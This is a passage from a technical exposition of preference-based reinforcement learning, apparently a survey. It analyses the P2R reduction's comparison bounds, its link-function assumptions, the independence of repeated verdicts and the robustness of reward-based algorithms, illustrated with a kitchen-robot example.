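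Because P2R's labels are gaps, the relevant dimension is that of a slightly larger class, R̄, which contains every function r + c with r in R and c a constant between −H and 0. For linear rewards, the constant acts as one extra feature that always equals 1, so d becomes d + 1. For tables, the dimension is still at most the number of entries, because a point depends on itself in any class. For other classes, Wang and colleagues prove only that the dimension of R̄ is at most of order H · dim(R, ε/2)^1.5/ε, which can be far larger than the dimension of R.

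Classes with small eluder dimension include more than linear models and their close relatives. Li and colleagues constructed a class with eluder dimension d that can be written as an increasing curve applied to a weighted sum only if the number of features is exponential in d. They also showed that eluder dimension can grow exponentially with the number of features for classes of rectified linear units, a simple building block of neural networks that outputs a weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The theorem about P2R still holds for such a reward class, but its limit on the number of comparisons may be too large to be useful.

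P2R's d measures the reward functions themselves, before the link function turns them into probabilities. In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) studied classes of the form σ(θ·φ) with a logistic σ. They proved that standard versions of the eluder dimension can grow exponentially with the range of the parameters, provided the number of features grows too. The exponent in their theorem contains a divisor of 4,300, so the proven growth becomes noticeable only for very large problems. P2R keeps this growth out of d, but a flat link function still affects P2R separately, through α.

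### Why the labels are accurate enough

Wang and colleagues state the guarantee for P2R as Theorem 4. It assumes that R contains r\*, and that σ is known, passes through 1/2 at 0 and has a slope of at least α > 0 everywhere between −H and H. It also assumes that the reward-based algorithm is g(ε)-robust. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns an ε-optimal policy within C(ε, δ) episodes even if every reward is wrong by up to g(ε). The settings are

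ε₀ = g(ε)/2, β = ε₀²/4, d = dim(R̄, ε₀), and m of order d ln(d/δ)/(α²ε₀²).

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the algorithm running on P2R's labels then finds an ε-optimal policy in the same C(ε, δ) episodes. The number of comparisons is at most of order

d²/(α² g(ε)²),

up to logarithmic factors.

The proof begins with the accuracy of a single label that comes from comparisons. Write h\*(τ) for the true gap r\*(τ) − r\*(τ₀). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent coin tosses strays from its expected value. Here it implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ′,

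|ō − σ(h\*(τ))| ≤ √(ln(2/δ′)/m).

P2R chooses r̂ so that σ(r̂) is as close to ō as possible. The true gap is one of the available choices, so σ(r̂) is at least as close to ō as σ(h\*(τ)) is. The two probabilities σ(r̂) and σ(h\*(τ)) therefore differ by at most twice the right-hand side. The slope bound turns this into a statement about rewards. Since σ rises by at least α for each unit of reward, two rewards whose probabilities differ by p can be at most p/α apart, and so

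|r̂ − h\*(τ)| ≤ (2/α) √(ln(2/δ′)/m).

Wang and colleagues require this error to be at most ε₀/(4√d), which holds once the number of comparisons m is at least 64 d ln(2/δ′)/(α²ε₀²). Halving either the allowed error or the slope α quadruples this minimum.

The owner has to judge at most d trajectories. Suppose the owner has already judged τ₁, …, τᵢ₋₁ and P2R now requests a judgment of τᵢ. Then B contains two functions whose gaps at τᵢ differ by at least 2ε₀. Both passed the test in step 5, so each is within a root-sum-of-squares distance of √β = ε₀/2 of the earlier labels. By the triangle inequality, the two functions are within ε₀ of each other in the same distance over the earlier trajectories, yet they differ by more than ε₀ at τᵢ. This makes τᵢ ε₀-independent of the earlier trajectories. The same holds for every trajectory the owner judges, and eluder dimension limits such a sequence to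 length d.

Comparing the two functions with each other follows Russo and Van Roy, who did so to limit how often a set of plausible functions can disagree widely about a chosen action. Wang and colleagues instead compare one of the functions with the true reward. They reach the same limit of d, but they assume the labels are accurate. The version here doesn't, so even an owner who answered by tossing a coin would have to judge at most d trajectories.

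The true reward must also survive every update. There are at most d labels from comparisons, so setting δ′ = δ/d makes all of them accurate at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The sum in step 5 for r\* is then at most

d · (ε₀/(4√d))² = ε₀²/16,

which is below β = ε₀²/4. P2R therefore never removes r\*. This step explains the factor of d in m. The errors of up to d labels add up in the sum, so each label has to be more accurate than it would need to be on its own.

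The last step is to bound the label error. A label from comparisons is within ε₀/(4√d) of the true gap h\*(τ). A label without comparisons comes from some r in B when the gaps under any two members of B differ by less than 2ε₀. Since r\* is also in B, this label is within 2ε₀ of h\*(τ). Cached labels are copies of earlier ones, so every label is within 2ε₀ = g(ε) of the true gap, which the algorithm tolerates by assumption. The algorithm therefore finds an ε-optimal policy for h\* within its usual C(ε, δ) episodes. The labels and the algorithm each fail with probability at most δ, so the overall success probability is at least 1 − 2δ.

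With m comparisons for each of the d trajectories, the total number of comparisons is on the order of d²/(α²g(ε)²). One factor of d is the number of trajectories, and the other comes from the extra accuracy.

The number of episodes doesn't appear in this expression, so P2R removes the main defect of the brute-force layer. If d is 50, the owner judges at most 50 different evenings, whether the robot trains for a thousand episodes or a million. Training pauses at most 50 times, and many people can make the m comparisons in parallel during each pause. However, if an algorithm's tolerance for errors, g(ε), shrinks as its number of episodes grows, the number of comparisons grows as well.

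### The missing constant

With P2R, the algorithm learns about h\*, the true reward minus the unknown constant r\*(τ₀). When the owner compares whole trajectories, this constant shifts every policy's value equally, so a policy that is ε-optimal for h\* is also ε-optimal for r\*.

The same holds for labels at every step if all episodes have H steps, as Wang and colleagues assume. Let c be the reward of the baseline state-action pair. Each label is too low by c, so each episode's total is too low by cH under any policy.

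The theorem covers only a fixed H, so the following point about episodes of varying length is an inference from the form of the labels. If an episode has L steps, its total is too low by cL, and this amount depends on the policy. Suppose the robot can end the evening early by switching itself off, and the baseline pair has a reward of 0.4.

| Policy | Steps | True reward per step | True total | Label per step | Total of the labels |
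|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thorough | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| quick | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The thorough policy is twice as good, but an algorithm that trains on these labels will learn the quick one. More comparisons wouldn't help, because every label in the table is already the exact gap between a step's reward and the baseline's. With rewards between 0 and 1, c can't be negative, so the shift can only penalize longer episodes. The shift could favor longer episodes in a task where each step has a reward of -1 until the robot finishes. If the baseline were one of these steps, they would all be labeled 0, and the robot would have no incentive to finish sooner.

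One remedy is to add idle steps after the robot switches off, so that the episodes have equal length. The owner then also has to compare being switched off with the baseline pair. If being switched off is worth 0, each idle step has a label of −0.4. The quick policy's six idle steps bring its total to −2, which restores the thorough policy's correct lead of 2. Using the switched-off state as the baseline would also work, because c would then be 0. Labels for whole trajectories avoid the problem because they subtract r\*(τ₀) once per episode, whatever its length, but they require a reward-based algorithm that can learn from a single reward at the end of each episode.

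## What must be known about how people choose?

P2R estimates the gap in reward between two evenings from how often the owner prefers one to the other. This relies on a model of how the owner chooses, and if the model is wrong, extra comparisons only narrow the estimate around a wrong number. Wang and colleagues state two numbered assumptions, one about the reward class and one about the link function. Their other assumptions are part of the definition of the comparison oracle or are introduced in the proof.

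| Assumption | What it does |
|---|---|
| A true reward r\* exists, and verdicts depend only on differences in it | Gives each trajectory one correct label and makes "ε-optimal" meaningful |
| The reward class R contains r\* | Lets P2R label a trajectory without a comparison when the remaining functions agree |
| The algorithm knows σ, and σ(0) = 1/2 | Converts a share of wins into a gap, and an even split into a gap of zero |
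| σ has a slope of at least α between −H and H | Ensures that a small error in the share causes only a small error in the gap |
| Repeated verdicts on one pair are independent | Lets P2R average the noise away |
| The owner compares only trajectories that the algorithm really produced | Spares the owner artificial scenes, where the other assumptions are least credible |

The four-candidate example showed how P2R fails if R lacks the true reward. A wrong guess about the link function is harder to notice, because it can still fit every verdict perfectly.

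### Two link functions, one set of verdicts

In 2023 Wang and colleagues proved that an algorithm that doesn't know the link function σ may be unable to tell which policy is best, even if there are only two possibilities for σ (Lemma 2). The proof is an example with three outcomes. In the kitchen, these could be a spotless room (s₁), a room with one dish left to soak (s₂), and a room with that dish broken (s₃). The algorithm knows exactly how often the owner prefers one outcome to another: s₁ to s₂ 70% of the time, s₂ to s₃ 80%, and s₁ to s₃ 90.3%.

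One possible link is the logistic curve. The other consists of straight pieces:

σ₂(x) = 0.5 + x for gaps from 0 to 0.3, and σ₂(x) = 0.8 + 0.516(x − 0.3) for larger gaps,

with σ₂(−x) = 1 − σ₂(x) for negative gaps. (The line has to flatten again before a gap of about 0.69, where it would reach 1, but no gap under σ₂ in the example exceeds 0.5.)

The robot can leave the dish to soak, which leads to s₂ for certain, or scrub it, which leads to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ with probability 0.39. Each link explains all three preference probabilities with its own set of rewards:

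| Link function | Reward of s₁ | Reward of s₂ | Reward of s₃ | Expected reward of scrubbing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 | soak |
| piecewise-linear | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 | scrub |

So the best action depends on the link, and no number of comparisons between these outcomes can reveal which link is the true one.

These figures correct two errors in the published proof. Both the conference paper and the November 2023 preprint by Wang and colleagues reverse the gamble's probabilities, giving 0.39 for s₁ and 0.61 for s₃. With those values, scrubbing would be worth −0.515 under the logistic link and −0.105 under the other, so soaking would be better under both. Swapping the probabilities makes the best action change between the links, but in the opposite direction to the one stated in the proof. The printed formula for σ₂ is also right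 only for positive gaps. At a gap of −0.5 it gives 0.387, but the probability that s₃ beats s₁ should be 0.097. The lemma holds once the example is corrected.

The possible loss in the example is small. By the same arithmetic, the best action changes only if the chance of a spotless kitchen is between 60% and about 62%, and the wrong choice loses at most 0.024 when the chance is 61%. The loss can be larger if σ could be any increasing curve. The three probabilities then imply only that the gap between s₁ and s₂ is smaller than the gap between s₂ and s₃. Gaps of 0.1 and 1 fit, as do gaps of 0.9 and 1. If scrubbing succeeded 75% of the time, it would be worth −0.175 with the first pair of gaps and +0.425 with the second.

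### Verdicts without noise

Knowing the link function σ isn't enough if σ is flat. In Lemma 3, an owner always picks the better evening, however small the difference, so σ jumps from 0 to 1 at a reward gap of zero and is flat everywhere else. Suppose the owner always prefers s₁ to s₂, s₂ to s₃ and s₁ to s₃. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 are consistent with these choices, and so are rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. If scrubbing now leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability, it is worth −0.25 with the first set of rewards and +0.25 with the second. The choices show the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, which are needed to value a gamble.

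*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) had already made this point with a similar example. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of earning some positive amount or losing 10. A person who never errs prefers the win to the safe result whether the win is worth 1 or 20, but the risk is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10.

An owner's inconsistency is therefore useful, because the rate of "wrong" verdicts shows how large a gap is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a general version. If verdicts on fragments of trajectories have logistic noise, their probabilities determine the whole reward function, except on transitions that can't happen. They even determine the absolute level of reward, which P2R can't recover. This is possible because the theorem allows a single step to be compared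 with an empty trajectory, which earns nothing and so serves as a zero point.

The slope bound α excludes the flat links of Lemma 3. P2R can still recover the gaps when the link has a small positive slope, but it needs more comparisons as α falls. Wang and colleagues conjecture that bounding the slope over a narrower range of gaps would be enough.

### Where order is enough

Both lemmas rely on an action with a chance outcome. Without chance, the order of the trajectories would be enough to find the best policy, though this is an inference from the examples, not a theorem in the paper. If the robot never slips and each policy leads to one certain trajectory, a policy's value is the reward of its trajectory. The best trajectory then wins at least half of its comparisons with every other, under any increasing link. Randomising between policies can't help, because an average can't exceed its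 largest value. P2R would still need to know the link, because it passes numerical rewards to the reward-based algorithm, but a different algorithm could use the order alone.

The inference covers only comparisons of complete episodes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports that noiseless verdicts can also fail to identify the reward in a task without chance. The numbers in Lemma 3 can be used to construct an example. Suppose an episode has two steps and the owner compares single steps, always preferring a good step to a middling one and a middling one to a bad one. The robot can take one good and one bad step, or two middling ones. Step rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the owner's verdicts and make the two middling steps better, with a total of 0 against −0.5. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit the same verdicts but make the good and bad steps better, with a total of 0.5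 against 0. Adding up steps, like averaging over chance, requires knowing how far apart the rewards are, so the version of P2R that compares single state-action pairs needs the link even in a predictable kitchen.

### Measuring gaps without the link

Lemma 2 also depends on having very few outcomes. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) studies policy learning when the link is completely unknown. Its Theorem 3 implies that a rich enough set of outcomes determines the rewards up to a shift and a positive scale factor, neither of which changes the ranking of policies by expected reward.

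The argument uses the fact that gaps add up: the gap between s₁ and s₃ is the gap between s₁ and s₂ plus the gap between s₂ and s₃. Suppose two sets of rewards, each with its own link, explain the same verdicts. Let m be the increasing function that converts gaps in one set into gaps in the other. Then

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

whenever three outcomes exist with gaps u and v between neighbours. With only three outcomes, this equation applies at very few points and leaves m largely free elsewhere. If outcomes exist at every spacing, the equation applies throughout the range, and its only increasing solutions are straight lines through zero. Mathematicians know it as Cauchy's functional equation.

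A ladder of kitchens illustrates this (the illustration isn't from the paper). The ladder starts at s₂ and goes down, and each kitchen loses to the one above it 60% of the time. Every rung is the same drop in reward, because pairs with the same win probability have the same gap, whatever the link is. Under the piecewise-linear link a rung is worth 0.1, and the kitchen three rungs below s₂ is exactly as bad as s₃. Under the logistic link a rung is worth 0.405, and that kitchen would still beat s₃ about 54% of the time. Comparing it with s₃ therefore distinguishes the two links. The algorithm can then measure the value of scrubbing in rungs, without learning how much reward a rung represents.

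P2R isn't designed to gather this evidence. It compares every trajectory with the same baseline, and those comparisons alone can't be used to test whether gaps add up. It also can't choose which kitchens to compare.

Kallus studies a simpler setting, with existing data and one-step episodes, and looks for the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed distance of a reference policy. One proposed method finds the increasing curve that best fits the verdicts for each candidate policy, then selects the policy with the best fit. Under further conditions, the selected policy converges to the optimal one as the data grow. This method works without knowledge of the link, but it doesn't provide a reward interface for an agent that is still exploring.

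Identification becomes harder when the owner has several aims. Drago and colleagues assume that each aim is a weighted sum of known features, and that the compared pairs differ in enough directions. With a single aim, verdicts from their model determine the weights. With two, the verdicts don't show which aim is which or how strongly the aims conflict. With three or more, infinitely many rotations of the aims produce the same verdicts. The total of the aims remains identifiable in every case, so an algorithm can still find the policy that is best for the total. The model relaxes the assumption that the owner always picks a side, but it assumes a particular formula for how people choose among the four possible answers.

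### Assuming the wrong link

How much harm a wrong link does depends on whether the curve's steepness or its shape is wrong.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) includes a constant γ in the Bradley-Terry model for the evaluator's expertise, so the probability of preferring τ₁ to τ₂ is σ(γ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))). If γ is 2 but P2R assumes it is 1, every accurate label is twice the true reward gap. Doubling the reward doesn't change which policy is best, so P2R still works if R contains the doubled reward function and the doubled gaps stay between −H and H.

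Assuming the wrong shape for the link changes the ratios between gaps. The careful policy always earns 6, and the hasty one earns 9 or 2 with equal probability. Suppose the owner's link is linear, (1 + gap/10)/2, but P2R assumes the logistic one and its baseline is an evening worth 2. Such a low baseline is plausible because it comes from random actions.

| Reward of the evening | True gap to the baseline | Share of wins | Label under the logistic link |
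|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 85% | 1.73 |
| 6 | 4 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The hasty policy's average label is 0.87 and the careful policy's is 0.85, so an agent that trains on these labels learns the hasty policy and loses 0.5 in true value. The calculation uses exact shares of wins, so the error comes entirely from the link. If the reward class is flexible enough to contain these distorted rewards, P2R cannot detect the error.

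*Mind the Gap* (2026) provides guarantees for preference learning when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The guarantees contain an extra term for the misfit. This term is the lowest average loss that a single scoring function in the class can achieve, minus the lowest average loss possible if each comparison could have its own best score. It is zero if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the class contains the true reward. Otherwise it can stay positive no matter how much data the learner collects. The analysis still assumes that one scoring function ranks all the options, so it doesn't cover cyclic preferences.

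### Comparing batches of evenings

Zhang and Ying's method doesn't require knowing the link function σ, and it works in general decision processes with random outcomes. They assume σ is smooth, increasing and symmetric between the two sides, with a positive slope at zero. The evaluator compares two batches of D trajectories each, and the choice depends on the difference between the batches' average rewards.

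Sign-SZPO makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, runs the old and new versions, and collects several batch comparisons between them. It then moves the parameters in the direction of the change if the new version wins the majority, and in the opposite direction if it loses. It uses only the sign of the difference in value, so it never has to invert σ.

The scrubbing example shows why batches help. In comparisons of single evenings, scrubbing beats soaking 0.61 × 70% + 0.39 × 20% = 50.5% of the time under either link. With batches of two, scrubbing wins 49.7% of the time under the logistic link and 50.5% under the piecewise-linear one. The majority now favours the better action under each link, which is soaking under the logistic link and scrubbing under the piecewise-linear one. By a normal approximation, confirming that 49.7% is below one half would take roughly 100,000 verdicts,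 whereas no number of verdicts on single evenings would show that soaking is better under the logistic link.

Getting around Lemma 2 this way makes the owner's job harder. The owner has to compare one spotless evening and one with a broken dish against two evenings of soaking, and choose by average reward. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not do this accurately for large batches. But small batches weaken the guarantee, because the evaluator may fail to distinguish policies whose values differ by less than roughly H/√D. The method also converges only to a stationary policy, one that no tiny change to the parameters would noticeably improve. Such a policy can be far from the best one, whereas Theorem 4 guarantees an ε-optimal policy.

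Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with simulated evaluators. They compared it with their earlier method ZPG, which inverts an assumed logistic link, and with an evolution strategy, which keeps whichever policy the evaluators prefer and assumes no link. The table gives the average final return over 50 runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic evaluators | HalfCheetah, linear evaluators | Hopper, logistic evaluators | Hopper, linear evaluators |
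|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

ZPG was slightly ahead when its assumption was right and lost 22% and 8% of its return when that assumption was wrong. Sign-SZPO lost at most 3%. The mismatch may not explain all of ZPG's loss, because the evolution strategy also lost 22% on Hopper without assuming any link. The linear evaluators may have been harder to learn from. The experiments also used single trajectories instead of batches, in environments with little randomness, so they provide little evidence about whether batches solve the problem in Lemma 2.

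### Asking the same person again

P2R collects m verdicts on the same pair of trajectories, about 7,000 in the four-candidate example. Its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the verdicts to be independent. An owner who remembers and repeats the first answer provides only one independent verdict. With H = 10, the label for τ₁ would then be 10 or −10 instead of 0.8, and P2R would remove all four candidates.

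With a correlation of just 0.01 between any two verdicts on a pair, their average is never more accurate than the average of 100 independent verdicts, by a standard variance calculation. The typical error of the label for τ₁ would then be about 0.22, more than four times the 0.05 that P2R's threshold allows there.

Recent data confirm that people contradict themselves, but the data don't establish independence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how language-model assistants should use stored information about their users, ten participants repeated earlier judgments after three days without seeing their previous choices. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Consistency was low when they had originally called one response only slightly better, as expected under the comparison oracle for small gaps.

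If the better response wins with probability p, two independent verdicts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 80%. But people with no preference would also agree with themselves 68% of the time if they repeated their old answer in 36% of cases and otherwise tossed a coin. The agreement rate can't distinguish these two cases, and P2R would recover the right gap only in the first. Its verdicts would probably also be more dependent than verdicts given days apart, because P2R collects them all at once.

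*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched two datasets of human preference scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. It concluded that a nontrivial fraction of the data may not reflect stable preferences. Random inconsistency of this kind isn't a problem for P2R, which allows for it. Systematic framing effects are more serious, because repeating a question in the same form would reproduce the bias.

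Asking m different people once each would avoid the problem of memory, but it requires them to share the same reward function. Suppose the new evening is better than the baseline by 3 for half of them and worse by 1 for the other half. Under the logistic link, people in the first half choose the new evening with probability 95% and people in the second half with probability 27%, which averages to 61%. As more people from this population are asked, P2R's label would approach 0.45 instead of the true average gap of 1.

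## Which reward-based algorithms can be reused?

Even if every assumption about the owner holds, P2R's labels are slightly wrong. An existing algorithm can run on them only if it tolerates errors of that size and can use the kind of label that the owner's comparisons produce. Most algorithms are designed for a reward after every step, but comparing whole evenings gives one number per evening.

### How much error an algorithm tolerates

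Wang and colleagues call this tolerance g(ε) in their theorem. If no reward is off by more than g(ε), the algorithm still finds an ε-optimal policy in its usual C(ε, δ) episodes, even when the errors follow the most damaging pattern.

This is a stricter requirement than tolerating noisy rewards. Noise averages out when the robot repeats a move, but P2R's errors persist because the cache returns the same label every time. If the label for loading a cup is 0.02 too high, it stays that way for the rest of training.

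Algorithms that keep a separate table entry for every state-action pair get their tolerance almost for free (Lemma B.4). Suppose such an algorithm finds an ε/2-optimal policy within C(ε/2, δ) episodes when the rewards are exact. In the same number of episodes, it finds an ε-optimal policy from rewards that are off by up to ε/(4H) per step. The proof is short:

1. The wrong rewards define another task, with the same kitchen and the same transition probabilities but a different reward table. The algorithm's guarantee holds for every reward table, so the policy π̂ that it returns is within ε/2 of the best for this other task.
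2. An episode has H steps, so switching between the two tables changes the value of any policy by at most H · ε/(4H) = ε/4.
3. Write V for values under the true rewards, V′ for values under the wrong ones and π\* for the truly best policy. Then

V(π\*) − V(π̂) ≤ (V′(π\*) + ε/4) − (V′(π̂) − ε/4) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

With H = 10 and ε = 1, the tolerance is 0.025 per step. In the worst case, the labels for the best policy are all too low, so its true value of 6 looks like 5.75, and the labels for another policy are all too high, so its true value of 5 looks like 5.25. The algorithm may return the other policy because they appear only 0.5 apart, and the true loss is then exactly 1.

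The first step of the proof relies on P2R's cache, because without it no single reward table would describe the labels. The tolerance also requires the algorithm to aim for ε/2 instead of ε. If the bound on the number of episodes scales as 1/ε², this quadruples it, so "no extra episodes" holds only up to a constant factor.

The argument doesn't apply to algorithms for problems too large for a table. Their guarantees assume that a given class of functions contains the true reward or value function, and slightly wrong labels can define a task whose reward or value function is outside that class, so these algorithms need their own robustness proofs. According to Wang and colleagues, many algorithms for linear problems already tolerate errors of order ε divided by a polynomial in H and the number of features.

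### UCBVI-BF, GOLF and OMLE

Wang and colleagues work out the guarantee for three algorithms. The table omits constants and factors logarithmic in the accuracy and the failure probability.

| Algorithm | Setting | Reward it needs | Tolerated error g(ε) | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF | a table of S states and A actions | one per step | ε/H | H³SA/ε² |
| GOLF | a class of N value functions, with Bellman eluder dimension d_BE | one per step | ε/(H√d_BE) | d_BE · H⁴ ln N/ε² |
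| OMLE | a class of M transition models with complexity d_P, and a reward class with eluder dimension d_R | one per episode | ε/√d_R | H² d_P n² ln M/ε² + H d_R n/ε |

The n in the last row is the number of exploration policies that OMLE runs in each round, and in many settings it is 1.

*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) introduces UCBVI-BF. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from its counts, adds a bonus to the reward of moves the robot has rarely tried, and computes the best policy with these estimates and bonuses by working backwards from the last step. The bonus leads the robot to try unfamiliar moves until it has enough data to judge them. The "BF" bonus depends on how much the value of the next state varies, which lowers the regret by a factor of √H compared with a simpler bonus.

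*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents the algorithm with the reward function as an input. P2R can't supply the whole function in advance, because it labels only what the robot has done. This gap looks easy to close, though the following fix is an inference. The algorithm is already optimistic, so it can assume that a move earns the highest possible reward until the robot tries it. One try is enough to learn the move's label, because the label never changes.

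The episode count for UCBVI-BF also leaves out a term in Azar and colleagues' regret bound that grows with S² and becomes negligible only after about H³S³A steps. For a kitchen with 200 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, that is 40 billion steps, or 4 billion episodes. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (2025) derives a bound of the same form, which still has a term in S². Since these bounds are upper limits, the algorithm may do well much sooner.

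GOLF suits kitchens with far too many states to list in a table. It works with Q-functions, which give the expected future reward if the robot takes a given action now and acts optimally afterwards. The true Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that an action's value equals its immediate reward plus the expected value of the best next action. GOLF keeps every candidate Q-function that nearly satisfies this equation on the data so far, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, and runs the policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state. The Bellman eluder dimension measures how many times candidates that nearly satisfy the equation on past data can still clearly violate it on new data.

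*Bellman Eluder Dimension*, which introduced GOLF, assumes that the class of candidate Q-functions contains the true one and is complete, meaning that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any candidate gives another member of the class. The reward appears in that equation, so P2R's labels affect both assumptions. Each label is lower than the true reward by c, the baseline's reward, which lowers the Q-function by c times the number of steps left. With c = 0.4 and ten steps, the shift is 4 at the first step and 0.4 at the last. A class that contains the true Q-function needn't contain the shifted one, so anyone who runs GOLF on P2R's labels should add shifted versions of the candidates to the class (again an inference).

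OMLE (optimistic maximum likelihood estimation) keeps a set of models of the environment instead of value functions. A transition model stays in the set if it makes the observed trajectories nearly as likely as the best-fitting model does. In each round, OMLE finds the combination of policy and model with the highest expected reward, runs that policy and updates the set. It also works for many problems in which the robot can't observe the whole state, for example because some cupboards are closed.

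The original OMLE assumes the reward is known, so Wang and colleagues had to modify it for use with P2R. Their version also keeps a set of reward functions, and removes a function if its total for any episode differs from the label by more than the tolerance g. The true reward function is never removed, because every label is within g of its total. The remaining functions can still be wrong about new episodes, but by the usual eluder dimension argument, their average error over many rounds is at most about √d_R · g. OMLE can therefore tolerate label errors of about ε/√d_R. If OMLE's internals can be modified, it can also learn from preferences directly, without P2R.

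Wang and colleagues expect that algorithms based on several other complexity measures would work too, after minor changes to make them robust.

### A conversion for any algorithm

If nobody has proved an algorithm robust, Lemma B.3 gives it some tolerance anyway. The idea is to hide small errors in the labels behind a large amount of deliberate noise. When an episode has the label r, the converter tosses a biased coin and tells the algorithm that the reward was

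+2H with probability 1/2 + r/(4H), and −2H otherwise.

The expected value of the toss is exactly r. With H = 10, an evening worth 6 becomes +20 in 65% of cases and −20 in 35%, and 0.65 · 20 − 0.35 · 20 = 6. If the label is too high by 0.1, the probability of +20 rises from 65% to 65.25%. The algorithm receives only the result of the toss, so it behaves almost exactly as it would with the correct label.

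The proof makes "almost" precise. If a label is wrong by at most g, the probability of either result changes by a factor of at most 1 + g/H. Over C episodes, the probability of a whole sequence of results therefore changes by a factor of at most

(1 + g/H)^C ≤ exp(Cg/H).

If g = 1/C, this factor is below e, and so below 3. Any event, including the algorithm returning a bad policy, is then at most three times as likely as with correct labels. If the algorithm runs with a failure probability of δ/3 instead of δ, the converted version fails with probability at most δ. It is therefore 1/C-robust, where C = C(ε, δ/3) is its number of episodes.

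The lemma assumes only that the algorithm's guarantee holds for random rewards of this size, so the algorithm's internal workings don't matter. The coin's values span a range of 4H, compared with H for the original totals, so C must be the number of episodes the algorithm needs with this much noise. Wang and colleagues state the conversion for one label per episode. With one label per step, there are H tosses per episode, and the same calculation gives a tolerance of 1/(HC).

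Wang and colleagues describe the conversion as effortless, but it makes the comparisons very expensive. They don't draw the following conclusion themselves, though it follows directly from their cost formula. Putting g = 1/C into d²/(α²g²) gives

d²C²/α²

comparisons. Doubling the number of episodes quadruples the number of comparisons, so the promise that the owner's work doesn't scale with the episodes is lost. If C is 10,000, each label has to be accurate to within 0.0001, and the formula gives 100 million times d²/α². Greater accuracy also becomes more expensive. With a tolerance proportional to ε, as for the three algorithms in the table, comparisons grow like 1/ε². If C itself grows like 1/ε², the converted algorithm's comparisons grow like 1/ε⁴.

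P2R can still need fewer comparisons than the brute-force layer in this case. Labelling all C episodes to the same accuracy would take on the order of C³/α² comparisons, which is more than P2R's d²C²/α² once C exceeds d². But the original promise holds only if the algorithm's tolerance depends on the problem and on ε, and not on how long the algorithm trains.

### One reward per step or one per episode

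UCBVI-BF and GOLF need a reward for every step. P2R can provide one if the owner compares single state-action pairs.

Comparing single moves correctly is hard because the oracle must judge only the immediate reward of each move, not what the move makes possible. Filling the sink earns nothing in itself, but an owner may well prefer it to wiping a clean table because the washing-up comes next. The label would then include the value of the washing-up, and the algorithm would count that value again when the washing-up happens.

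Comparing whole evenings avoids this problem, but each evening gets only one number. The algorithm has to work out which of the ten moves led to it, which is called the credit assignment problem. Passing the label to the algorithm as the reward of the last step, with zeros before it, breaks the assumption that a reward depends only on the current state and action. Two evenings can end in the same state with the same last move but should get different labels, because the robot left the tap running for six steps on one of them. A table with one entry per state-action pair can't hold both labels. Including the whole history in the state would fix that, but it would make the table far too large.

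One exception is when the owner cares only about how the kitchen looks at the end. The label is then, by definition, an ordinary reward for the final state, so any standard algorithm can use it.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies the same difficulty for algorithms that learn from existing data and can't explore. It constructs a hard problem with two actions and deterministic transitions. Replacing the H separate rewards with a single number still increases the amount of data needed there, so the increase comes from compressing the rewards, not from having to explore or estimate the transitions.

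### Learning from outcomes

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm for exactly this kind of feedback. It receives one number at the end of each episode, whose average is the episode's total reward, and it works with a class of Q-functions and a class of per-step reward functions. Each round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm chooses a Q-function and a reward function together. The pair scores well if the Q-function promises a high value at the start, if the two nearly satisfy the Bellman equation on past data, and if the reward function's totals match the outcomes so far.
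2. For each h from 1 to H, it runs an episode that follows the chosen Q-function for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest.
3. It adds these H episodes and their outcomes to the data.

At the end it returns a random mixture of the policies from all rounds. The second step helps with credit assignment. An episode that switches to the reference policy after step 4 and one that switches after step 5 use different policies only at step 5, so the difference between their average outcomes shows the value of that decision. The first step chooses the two functions jointly because fitting the reward function on its own beforehand can fail.

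For total rewards scaled to between 0 and 1, the algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy in about

C_cov · d · H³/ε²

episodes. Here d is not an eluder dimension. It measures the size of the function classes, and is roughly the number of parameters when the functions have finitely many.

The coverability C_cov depends on the environment but not on the reward. It is the smallest number for which we can choose one distribution over state-action pairs for each step, so that no policy visits any pair with more than C_cov times the probability that the step's distribution gives it. In a tabular environment with S states and A actions, C_cov is at most SA, because the uniform distribution gives each pair probability 1/(SA) and no policy can visit a pair with probability above 1. C_cov can also be small when there are very many states, as in a huge kitchen, if all the robot's policies lead to similar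 situations.

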